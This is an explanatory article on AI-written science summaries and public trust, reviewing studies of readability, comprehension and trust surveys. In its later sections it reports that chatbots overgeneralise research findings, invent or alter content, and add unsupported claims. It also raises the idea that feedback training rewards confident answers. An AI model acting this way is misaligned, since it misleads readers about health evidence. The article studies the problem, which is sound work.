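# AI-generated science communication and public trust

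## Science communication, trust and the places where AI enters

Science communication means informing people outside a field about its research through news, press releases, summaries, posts, videos or conversation. Until recently, people such as researchers, press officers, journalists and museum staff wrote nearly all of it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions) for part of the writing, and many now put their questions about science straight to a chatbot. Researchers want to know how this affects readers' understanding, trust and beliefs. These are different questions, since a text that does well on one can do badly on another.

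### From the journal paper to the reader

In a hypothetical study, a university team recruits 90 adults over 60 who have high blood pressure and gives half of them a daily glass of beetroot juice. After six weeks, the juice drinkers' systolic pressure, the upper number of a reading, averages four points lower than the others'. The team publishes the result in a journal. The university's press office condenses the paper into a one-page release, a journalist turns the release into a story, and a reader sees the headline "Beetroot juice cuts blood pressure". At every step someone decides what to leave out, often details such as the participants' age, the length of the study and the number of people in it.

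People made these cuts badly long before AI. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked for the step at which exaggeration came in. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and the 668 news stories that followed. Exaggerated stories tended to follow exaggerated press releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found the same link in material from 2014 and 2015. Journalists were often repeating claims that the university had already inflated. Scientists approve these releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science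 News*. The inflated releases did not seem to win more coverage.

Language models can now be used at any of these steps, starting with the paper. Researchers in Tübingen and Ghent looked for words that language models overuse and found an excess of them in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025 (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026). *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives a far lower figure, around 10% of all papers published in 2024. The two estimates differ in year, field and method, so comparing them doesn't show a ninefold rise. Neither figure means that a model wrote the papers, because light polishing of a researcher's English can leave the same traces as drafting.

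The next stage is the press release, which press officers can have a model draft. Researchers can first practise explaining their work to a model. In *LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026), Alshomary, Li and colleagues trained models to interview scientists as a reporter would, with questions about what a term means or why the research matters. They trained the models on some 18,000 pairs of papers and press releases, selected from about 41,000 for the quality of the releases. In newsrooms, according to *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), models now help with research, drafting and editing, and can rewrite one report for different readers. Scientists can also bypass the press office and newsroom by having a model turn a paper into a short video, which is the idea behind *PaperTok* (2026).

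AI brings the biggest change at the last step of science communication, where information reaches the public. A reader who asks a chatbot whether beetroot juice lowers blood pressure gets an answer that no scientist or editor has reviewed. Sumner and colleagues could check 462 press releases years later because the texts still existed, whereas a chatbot's answer may appear only once, to one person.

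When a model summarises the beetroot paper, it receives the paper's text and an instruction such as "explain this simply". It then generates the summary a word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned in training to compute which continuation is likely given the text so far. This basic procedure doesn't compare the finished sentences with the paper, though a developer or an editor can add that check.

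In *Generative AI in SciComm* (2026), on the PLOS SciComm blog, Apeksha Srivastava describes asking ChatGPT to explain a black hole in simple words. ChatGPT compared it to "a super-powerful vacuum cleaner". Srivastava's 12-year-old cousin found this relatable and fascinating, and seemed to get the general idea. Srivastava counts that as a success, and in one way it was, but black holes don't suck things in like a vacuum cleaner. If a black hole with the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in the same orbit.

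### Five outcomes

So "did it work?" is too vague a question to ask about a piece of science communication. Researchers measure at least five different things:

- Comprehension is how well a reader can state, or answer questions about, what a text says. The usual instrument is a short quiz.
- Perceived credibility is how believable a reader judges the text to be, whether or not it is true.
- Trust in the author is willingness to rely on whoever stands behind the text: a scientist, a magazine, an AI system.
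- Trust in science generally is willingness to rely on scientists as a group, or on their work as a whole.
- Belief change is a measured shift in what a person holds to be true, compared with people who did not see the text.

A reader who fully understands a wrong summary will get full marks on a comprehension quiz written from that summary, so it matters a lot whether the researchers wrote their questions from the summary or from the original paper.

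Researchers usually split trust in scientists into competence (whether scientists are good at their work), integrity (whether they are honest), benevolence (whether they mean well by the public) and openness (whether they listen). A person can think a scientist is brilliant and still suspect that the scientist is serving a drug company's interests.

Joan, an invented reader of the invented beetroot trial, is 67 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. She reads a summary of the trial on the university's website, with a label at the bottom saying that AI wrote it. Afterwards she can say who took part and for how long, which she could not have done from the paper's abstract. She found the text clear and believable, but the label annoyed her, and she now thinks a little less of the press office because she doubts that anybody there bothered to check the summary. Her trust in science has not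 changed, because it rests on decades of dealing with doctors. She still does not believe that beetroot juice does anything, since her sister drank it for a year to no effect. A study of Joan could correctly find that the AI summary helped if it measured only comprehension, or that it did harm if it measured only trust in the author.

### How researchers measure an effect

Sumner and colleagues' press release research was observational, so it leaves open whether exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. Some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, in which case both would do so even if the journalists never read the release.

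A randomised experiment closes that gap. Suppose researchers recruit 200 people and randomly assign half to read the AI summary of the beetroot paper and half to read its original abstract. The second half is the control group, which shows what happens without the AI summary. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in schooling, blood pressure and how much they already trusted scientists. If the groups' scores then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the text.

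In a within-subjects design, each person tries both versions, so differences between people don't distort the comparison and the study needs fewer participants. But trying the first version can affect how someone responds to the second, so careful researchers vary the order. Alshomary and colleagues used this design to compare their trained interviewer with a general-purpose model. Doctoral students in computer science talked to one system for ten minutes, wrote a lay summary (a short account for non-specialists) of one of their own papers, and answered questions about the experience. They then repeated the process with the other system and another of their papers. Most preferred the trained interviewer, but this doesn't show whether readers would have understood the resulting summaries better.

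To compare effects across studies that use different quizzes and scales, researchers often convert them to Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores typically lie from their average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people who read the AI summary average 6.8 out of 10 on the quiz, the control group averages 6.0, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.4 means the average summary reader scores higher than about 66% of the control group, but many people in the control group still score higher than many summary readers. If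 scores were twice as spread out, the same 0.8-point difference would give a d of only 0.2.

### How much people trust scientists now

The broadest measurement of the four components comes from Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Between November 2022 and August 2023 they surveyed 71,922 people, using twelve questions about scientists' trustworthiness. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) the average was 3.62, and no country came out low overall. Competence scored 4.02, integrity 3.58, benevolence 3.55 and openness 3.33. Treated as a Cohen's d, the gap between competence and openness is about 0.9, which is large. While 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. (Small differences between countries mean little here, because the team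 could not establish that a 4 in one language is the same as a 4 in another.)

Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science*, published in January 2026, surveyed 5,281 UK adults in 2025 and found that 82% agreed that scientists make a valuable contribution to society. Trust depended heavily on who employed the scientists. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers* reports that 87% trusted university scientists to follow the rules of their profession, compared with 48% for scientists in private companies other than drug firms. A separate poll of 4,262 UK adults by the Policy Institute at King's College London, described in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), found a similar split. In that poll, 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten and only 5% at three or less, but the share giving seven or more fell to 34% for scientists in private companies.

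These numbers are high, although people often claim that trust in science is falling everywhere. Times Higher Education reported the Ipsos results under the headline *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026), which claims a decline but not a worldwide one. Cologna and colleagues surveyed each country only once, so their results are evidence against the idea that trust is low but can't show whether it is falling. The best source for trends is the Global Monitor from Wellcome (2026), a British health research foundation, with three waves of the same survey in 108 countries. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* and Dementia Researcher's *Wellcome Global Monitor 2026* (2026) both report its figures. For the United States, *Americans' confidence in scientists* by Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) of the Pew Research Center gives a time series.

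| Share of people who… | Before the pandemic | 2020 | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trust science at least "some", 108 countries | 77% (2018) | 80% | 72% (2025) | Gavi |
| trust scientists "a lot", same survey | 34% (2018) | 43% | 32% (2025) | Dementia Researcher |
| have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, US | – | 87% | 77% (published 2026) | Kennedy and Kikuchi |
| trust government scientists to follow the rules, UK | 76% (2019) | – | 69% (2025) | Ipsos |
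| trust private companies' scientists to follow the rules, UK | 57% (2019) | – | 48% (2025) | Ipsos |
| think the science information they hear is generally true, UK | 50% (2019) | – | 40% (2025) | Ipsos |
| think scientists adjust findings to get the answers they want, UK | 31% (2019) | – | 24% (2025) | Ipsos |

Whether trust is falling "everywhere" depends on the starting year. The share of people who trust science "a lot" fell in all 14 of the Monitor's world regions after the pandemic peak in 2020. Compared with 2018, it is lower in five regions, about the same in seven, and higher in Western and Southern Europe, according to Dementia Researcher. Mark Henderson, a Wellcome director, said at the launch that "There isn't a crisis or a wholesale collapse". That seems fair, though the rise from 13% to 19% in people with little or no trust is not negligible.

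Since 2019, the share of people in Britain who trust scientists in government and companies has fallen, but so has the share who suspect scientists of bending their results. Much of the change was toward neutral answers rather than hostile ones. Part of it may also be an artifact of the survey method, because Ipsos switched from face-to-face interviews to a mostly online survey, and people tend to be more polite to an interviewer than to a web form. In its *Scope and Approach*, Ipsos urges caution about one-off changes.

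Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that high overall trust can coexist with pockets of distrust that show up in what people do, such as refusing to follow scientific advice. Trust also varies with financial circumstances. In the Monitor, 39% of people living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those struggling financially. If general trust depends on such circumstances, one well-written summary is unlikely to change it much.

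Philippa Michael of Wellcome told SciDev.Net, in the article that Gavi carried, that the Monitor shows where trust has fallen since 2020 but not why. In the United States, AI could not have caused the original fall. According to Kennedy and Kikuchi, American confidence in scientists had already fallen to about its present level by December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

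## AI-written lay summaries of research papers

Many journals now ask for a lay summary as well as an abstract, but most researchers have no training in writing lay summaries. A language model could write them by rewording the existing abstracts. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, tried this with the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a general science journal that introduced lay summaries, called "significance statements", in 2012. Markowitz first measured how simple the texts were and then gave some of them to readers.

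### Measuring simplicity

Markowitz collected 34,584 PNAS papers that had both an abstract and a lay summary, and used software to score every text on three measures:

- Common words: the percentage of the text's words that appear in a dictionary of everyday English. Writing "job" instead of "occupation" makes a text simpler in this sense.
- Readability: the Flesch reading ease score, which depends on the length of words and sentences.
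- Analytic style: how formal the writing is, going by its small words. Articles and prepositions push the score up, while pronouns and adverbs, which are more typical of stories, push it down.

The measures use different scales, so Markowitz converted each score into standard deviations above or below the average before combining them:

simplicity = common words + readability − analytic style

The Flesch score comes up in most studies of lay summaries, so it helps to see what goes into it:

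reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. A score in the 60s suits high school students, and anything under 30 is for advanced readers. The formula doesn't measure accuracy. For an invented trial, the correct summary "Beetroot juice lowered blood pressure in older adults" scores 61. Changing "lowered" to "raised" increases the score to 72 because "raised" has one syllable fewer, even though the sentence now reports the opposite of what the trial found.

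By these measures, the lay summaries PNAS authors wrote were only slightly simpler than their abstracts (d = 0.31 on the combined index). Average reading ease was 12.96 for the summaries and 12.49 for the abstracts, a difference no reader would notice.

Markowitz then picked 800 of the abstracts at random and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write a lay summary of each. The instructions followed the journal's guidance to authors: at most 120 words, few numbers, and a level that a scientist from another field could follow. GPT-4's summaries were simpler than the human ones by d = 0.58, on top of the small simplification the authors had already made in their lay summaries. Most of the difference came from word choice, with common words making up 75.5% of GPT-4's summaries and 69.8% of the human ones. Reading ease rose only from 12.9 to 17.6, which is still very hard to read, and the style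 was no less formal.

Models don't always write more simply than people do. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of extremely short summaries, found that models' summaries scored as harder to read on seven readability formulas than those written by researchers, and harder even than the original abstracts.

### Two experiments with readers

Psychologists have reason to expect readers to view an author somewhat more favourably when the writing is simple. Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, feels pleasant, and people tend to use their feelings as evidence when they judge what they are reading. A reader who finds a summary easy to read may therefore think better of the scientist behind it, despite having learned nothing about that scientist's honesty or skill.

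To test this, Markowitz recruited 274 people in the United States and gave each of them three summaries to read. Chance decided whether they saw GPT-4's version or the human one. They then rated "the scientist who wrote this summary" on seven-point scales, even where GPT-4 had written it. A second experiment had 250 new participants, who read five summaries each and also answered questions about the content. In both, readers found the AI versions much clearer, by 1.5 points in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Their opinions of the author moved far less:

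| Average rating, 1 to 7 | First experiment, AI text | First experiment, human text | Second experiment, AI text | Second experiment, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author is trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Author is credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Author is intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
| A human wrote this | 4.80 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 4.27 |
| AI wrote this | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.08 |

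In the first experiment, the gains in trustworthiness and credibility were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gains that large. In the second, both ratings also rose, but chance could explain the increases. Even the larger gain was modest, as the version people read accounted for 1.5% of the variation in their trustworthiness ratings.

The drop in perceived intelligence appeared both times. This is somewhat at odds with the theory, because earlier fluency research that Markowitz cites found that simple words make an author seem more intelligent. Scientists might still benefit overall if the gain in trust is reliable. In the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, people rated scientists' competence well above their openness, so seeming slightly less intelligent would probably hurt scientists less than seeming more trustworthy would help them.

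Markowitz measured comprehension in two ways. After each summary, readers answered one multiple-choice question, written by Google's Gemini model to be answerable from either version. They then described the study in their own words on a separate page, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4, graded the descriptions for accuracy without being told which version each person had read. Readers of the AI summaries did better on the two measures combined. Nearly all of the evidence came from the descriptions, which averaged 0.92 for the AI versions and 0.72 for the human ones, while the multiple-choice difference was not significant. Readers of the AI versions also rated their own understanding about one point higher on the seven-point scale.

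### Was it the AI or the simplicity?

From 800 pairs of summaries, Markowitz selected those with the widest gap in common words, using five pairs in the first experiment and twenty in the second. Testing extreme pairs is a sensible way to find out whether simplicity matters at all, but it's a poor guide to what would happen if PNAS switched to GPT-4. The trustworthiness gain fell from 0.28 in the first experiment to 0.07 in the second. Markowitz suggests that the narrower gap in wording may explain the drop, in which case an average pair might show no gain.

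The experiments also did not include a version simplified by a person. A good press officer given the same abstract and an hour might have written something that was just as easy to read and that readers liked just as much. So the results support simple writing over complex writing, and GPT-4 is one way to produce it. The case for using AI specifically rests mostly on saving time and money. McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, timed ten professional medical writers and found that a summary took 165 minutes from scratch but 98 minutes when they started from a draft by a specialised AI tool. Some of the team work for the company that makes the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

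The grading may also have favored the GPT-4 summaries, because GPT-4 both wrote them and was one of the two graders. People who have just read a text tend to borrow its phrases, and a language model may give higher marks to phrasing that resembles its own. Hiding the condition from the graders doesn't prevent this, because the phrasing is still in the answer. There is no evidence that this happened, but the advantage was not significant on the multiple-choice question, which this bias could not have affected.

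No expert compared GPT-4's summaries with the papers, a check Markowitz recommends for future work. Readers could therefore have earned some of their good comprehension scores by repeating mistakes in the summaries, and language models often state findings more broadly than the study supports.

### Do readers understand more?

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, which used more questions and chose its papers at random. They took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a published lay summary by a human, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, with prompts that stressed different qualities such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source. The readers, 150 American crowd workers without medical training, rated the AI and human summaries about equally, but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions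 correctly after reading the human ones. How much they could recall in their own words did not differ significantly.

The standard readability formulas scored GPT-4's versions as easier, but people in this study understood them less well. The formulas also showed no significant difference between the human lay summaries and the technical abstracts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that researchers keep using such scores because testing on people is slow and expensive.

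Guo and colleagues probably got a different result from Markowitz mainly because they didn't select pairs in which the AI version was unusually simple. They also asked three questions about each text, covering the study's motivation, methods and results, and had a Meta model write the questions so that they wouldn't favour GPT-4's phrasing. The weak point is the crowd workers' responses, because only 459 of the 1,346 complete ones passed a strict filter for attention and timing, and the main comparison used all 1,346. But careless answers are more likely to blur a difference between two groups than to create one. Guo's study is better evidence than Markowitz's of what an average GPT-4 summary does for an average lay reader, though one study of one model from 2023 can't settle the question.

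Newer models that tailor summaries to individual readers may do better. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay readers read three summaries from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, written by the reviews' authors or editors. For three other reviews, the readers first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a personalised summary. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 points after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the human ones. Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the AI summaries and 13 scored lower.

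The design mixes several things together, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Readers in the AI condition had asked questions about the research before they saw the summary, and it would be odd if that taught them nothing. The AI condition always came second, so practice may have helped. And the 50 were the people who stayed to the end, out of 83 who completed the first stage. What the study does show fairly well is that readers are bad judges of their own understanding. They rated the AI summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, but a person's ratings had practically no correlation with that person's comprehension score. (Guo and colleagues did find a positive link between the two, though a weak one.)

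Personalising also made the summaries less accurate. In a separate test without readers, Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without a profile of the reader, and checked the added background explanations against short extracts from the medical literature. The extracts supported 64% of the added claims in the ordinary summaries and only about 50% in the personalised ones. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since five extracts can't cover everything, and GPT-5.2 itself did the checking. But the drop makes sense, because a model has less source text to draw on when it explains things beyond the abstract.

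### Quality and accuracy

Other trials asked people to judge the summaries without testing what they had learned. The most careful of these, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), compared the published lay summaries of 18 recent Cochrane reviews with ones that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the abstracts. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed the 36 identically formatted summaries without knowing which ones ChatGPT-4o had written. The aim was to show that the AI summaries were non-inferior, meaning no more than one point worse on a ten-point scale.

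ChatGPT's summaries scored higher than the human-written ones, with a median of 10 against 8 for readability and 9 against 8 for information and level of detail. Assessors would have submitted 64% of the AI summaries without changes, compared with 36% of the human ones. The editors also used a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance. In 94% of their ratings, they judged that ChatGPT's summaries met the standard for reporting results, against 61% for the human summaries. For explaining the limits of the evidence, the figures were 64% and 36%, so even ChatGPT's summaries often failed to warn readers properly about those limits.

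The two editors were also co-authors of the trial, which recruited its lay assessors through personal networks and social media. The results also depend on the prompt. Early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content, and the team revised the prompt until this stopped. The final prompt spelled out Cochrane's guidance in detail, but nobody knows how closely the human authors had followed it. A journal whose authors use only the prompt "summarise this for the public" should not expect the same results.

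In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists read simplified summaries from fields other than their own and preferred the AI version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The simpler wording was sometimes less precise, for instance when a generic phrase replaced a technical term such as "NP-hard". Readers' preferences matter because people don't finish texts they dislike, but given the results from Guo and colleagues, preferences can't replace a comprehension test.

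*Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* (Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 204 prostate cancer articles from the journal *Cancers*. The team had ChatGPT summarise every abstract twice, once with a prompt based on the journal's instructions and once with an extended prompt that asked for simpler language. Median reading ease was 20 for the summaries by the articles' own authors, 36 with the basic prompt and 47 with the extended one. The team classed 79% of the extended-prompt summaries as high quality, compared with 55% of the basic-prompt summaries and 5% of the authors' own.

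Much of the gap in that last comparison comes from the definition of "high quality." A summary had to score at least 30 for reading ease, and ChatGPT's extended prompt included an instruction to aim for the highest possible score on the same formula. Summaries also had to be 120 to 150 words long. The authors' summaries had a median of 117 words, so many missed the minimum by a sentence or less, though the journal had published them.

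The accuracy ratings are more informative. Two of the researchers, both experienced clinicians, compared each summary with its abstract without knowing who had written the summary. They gave full marks to 79–82% of the AI summaries and 62–71% of the authors' own. No patients or other lay readers took part, which Rinderknecht and colleagues call the study's most important limitation.

The evidence on accuracy also conflicts. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Model Chatbots*, Mondal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared lay summaries from six chatbots with 30 written by humans, all published before ChatGPT existed. Three of the team rated the texts on ten-point scales and scored humans and chatbots about the same for overall quality. For accuracy, the human summaries averaged 9.4, and every chatbot scored significantly lower, from 9.1 for Meta AI to 8.2 for Gemini. Gemini's summaries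 were also the shortest and by far the easiest to read. *FactPICO* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in summaries of medical trials, where GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote more simply than the weaker model Alpaca but added more incorrect information.

The two teams of raters may have reached different results because they compared the chatbots with different human writers. The writers in *Cancers* were not very good at lay summaries, but the ones Mondal and colleagues found were. The gap between chatbots and humans is small in both studies. Both also judged the summaries against the abstract, so a summary that repeated an exaggeration in the abstract would lose no marks for it.

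Readers may also want things that none of these scores measure. Wade, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, held workshops with 97 people in Louisville, Kentucky, most of them teenagers in a mentoring programme. Participants compared summaries that GPT-4o had written from three different prompts:

- A 600-word narrative struck members of a community advisory board as long and dense, like a condensed research paper.
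- A 300-word list of bullet points was easy to skim, but readers found that it oversimplified and left out context.
- A version with headings, key findings and definitions of technical terms was the favourite.

Participants in workshops run by Wade and colleagues wanted summaries of about 300 to 400 words that defined terms before giving the findings and explained why the research mattered to them. The adults also asked for some acknowledgement that pollution falls more heavily on certain neighbourhoods. A summary could have an excellent Flesch score and contain none of this. Wade and colleagues wrote a final prompt from the feedback but did not systematically test it with the participants. The workshops can help with choosing a prompt, but they had no human-written summaries for comparison and no comprehension questions, so they don't help with deciding whether a model or a person should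 write the summary.

### Readers' guesses about the author

Readers are poor at telling which summaries AI wrote. In both of Markowitz's experiments, people agreed more that a human had written the text when GPT-4 had written it than when a person had. They seem to have taken complexity as a sign of machine writing.

The Cochrane trial shows the same tendency. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues report that assessors correctly identified only 20% of ChatGPT's summaries, but that figure counts declining to guess as a failure to identify the author. When assessors did guess, they answered "human" for 39 of 53 AI texts (74%) and 26 of 55 human texts (47%). Random guessing would have given about half in each case, so the assessors were detecting a real difference between the texts but mistaking signs of AI authorship for signs of human authorship.

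In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers compared research abstracts written by a human, written by a model, and written by a human then edited by a model. The edited abstracts received 45% of preferences, and the other two kinds received 27% to 28% each. One participant thought a human-written abstract came from "a non-english speaker" or an AI. Some model-written texts seemed human because of their academic tone and use of pronouns.

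Because of these mistakes, the ratings in blinded trials mostly reflect the text rather than people's opinions of AI. If a journal labeled its summaries as AI-written, those opinions could affect how readers judge them, and labels can lower trust.

### The easiness effect

A clear, accurate and well-liked summary can still leave readers too sure of themselves. In what psychologists call the easiness effect, lay readers find a scientific text more credible when it is easy to understand, feel more confident judging its claim on their own, and see less need to ask an expert.

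*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2016) compared articles for the general public with articles for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims after reading the popular articles, the British Psychological Society reported. They also trusted their own judgement more and had less desire to consult someone knowledgeable, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Joan, the invented reader with high blood pressure, might read an easy summary of the beetroot trial and feel able to decide for herself whether she still needs her tablets. If she had tried to read the full paper instead, she would probably have gone to her doctor, if only because she couldn't follow it.

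There are two explanations, and both can be true. One is processing fluency again. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, and familiar claims feel true. The other is that readers mistake simple text for a simple subject. They understood the article, so they conclude that there can't be much more to the subject.

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* pointed out that the study had 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a field with a poor record of replication. That criticism was fair at the time, but studies have since found the effect repeatedly in medicine, climate policy, technology and educational research. Much of this work comes from Scharrer and collaborators, and some from other teams. Salzmann and colleagues (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, review these studies and add an experiment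 with 179 university students, who watched animated versions of psychology abstracts. Those who got the plain-language versions found the research easier to understand and more credible, and felt more able to evaluate it. Some students first watched a video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it, but this made no difference.

The effect has limits. In *Information easiness affects non-experts' evaluation of scientific claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change, and found that easy wording helped only the arguments that fitted this belief. Other researchers have found a "scientificness effect", in which references and details of method make a text more credible even though they make it harder to read. In one study that Salzmann and colleagues review, people who read plain-language summaries were more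 interested in getting the full paper, whereas overconfident readers would be expected to be less interested.

These studies used texts simplified by people, so applying their findings to AI summaries requires a small extrapolation. This seems reasonable because the proposed causes concern how easy the text is to read, and because Markowitz's readers reported understanding more after the AI versions but didn't show a matching gain on the multiple-choice question.

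Extra confidence does no harm when a summary is accurate, and it may help people act on good evidence. But easy wording also makes false claims more persuasive. In a 2022 experiment by Scharrer's group, also covered in the review by Salzmann and colleagues, lay readers saw scientific misinformation in easy and difficult versions, some with a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed it. The warnings made readers more sceptical and more eager to consult an expert, but the easy versions were still more persuasive than the difficult ones, with or without a warning.

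## Chatbot summaries that overstate research findings

A clear summary with nothing invented can still mislead by leaving out details that limit a finding. Such a summary overgeneralises, meaning that it states the finding more broadly than the study supports. Readers rarely notice because nothing in the summary shows that details are missing. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models overgeneralise by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts.

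### Three kinds of broadening

Suppose the abstract of the invented beetroot trial reports that systolic pressure fell in 30 of the 45 adults over 60 who drank the juice daily for six weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee counted three ways in which a summary can broaden such a result:

- Generic statements: "Beetroot juice lowers blood pressure." A generic is a general claim in the present tense with no "some", "most" or "75%" to limit it. It could refer to some people, most people or everyone, and the reader has to guess which. The age group and the six weeks have also gone.
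- Past to present tense: "Two in three older adults see their blood pressure fall when they drink beetroot juice." The proportion is still there, so this isn't a generic, but a report of what happened to 45 people has become a claim about what happens to older adults.
- Advice to act: "Older adults with high blood pressure should drink beetroot juice." The trial didn't test whether the juice prevents strokes, or whether it suits someone prone to kidney stones, so it can't support a recommendation by itself.

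The coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results contained at least one of these and "restricted" otherwise. They did not judge whether the general statement was true. If twenty other trials had found the same thing about beetroot juice, the general statement might be reasonable, but a summary that introduced it would still count as broader than its source.

### How the test worked

The source texts were 100 full-length articles reporting clinical studies and 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and half from four journals that cover many fields, including *Nature* and *Science*.

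Peters and Chin-Yee's team used three main prompts. One only asked for a summary. Another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Two experts then coded every text using criteria the team had registered in advance. The team reports that a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the two experts. When the team gave some models the same texts again, the overall results barely changed.

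Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. The team tested the newer models on the medical abstracts, where a summary could far more often add a generalisation that its source didn't contain.

| Share of summaries with a generalised conclusion (medical abstracts themselves: 20%) | Plain prompt | "Step by step" prompt | "No inaccuracies" prompt |
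|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The study's best-known figure is that the worst models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This range comes from subtracting the abstracts' own rate of 20% from the models' rates. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, slightly overstated the result by claiming that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study counted conclusions that were broader than the source, some of which may well have been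 correct.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, is borderline because its result passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance but not the stricter one the team had set for this comparison. The Claude models did best, with no significant difference from the abstracts, but this doesn't prove that they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised at twice the rate of the abstracts, and with only 100 texts a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

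Newer models generally overstated findings more often. The rate rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, with each new version of Claude, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, but fell with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human feedback may be the cause. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer confident answers that seem widely applicable, a model can learn to leave out qualifications. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

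### Asking for accuracy

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain prompt, though the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3 times. DeepSeek's rate of generalised conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 31% to 24%.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of a pink elephant when they try not to. They say the idea is untested, and an effect found in human minds is weak evidence about a language model. The particular wording may also have mattered. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* wanted tests of more prompts and of texts in languages other than English.

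### Do people do any better?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbot summaries of the 100 full-length articles with human-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The human summaries were about as likely as the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. For the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds were 4.85 times those for the human summaries.

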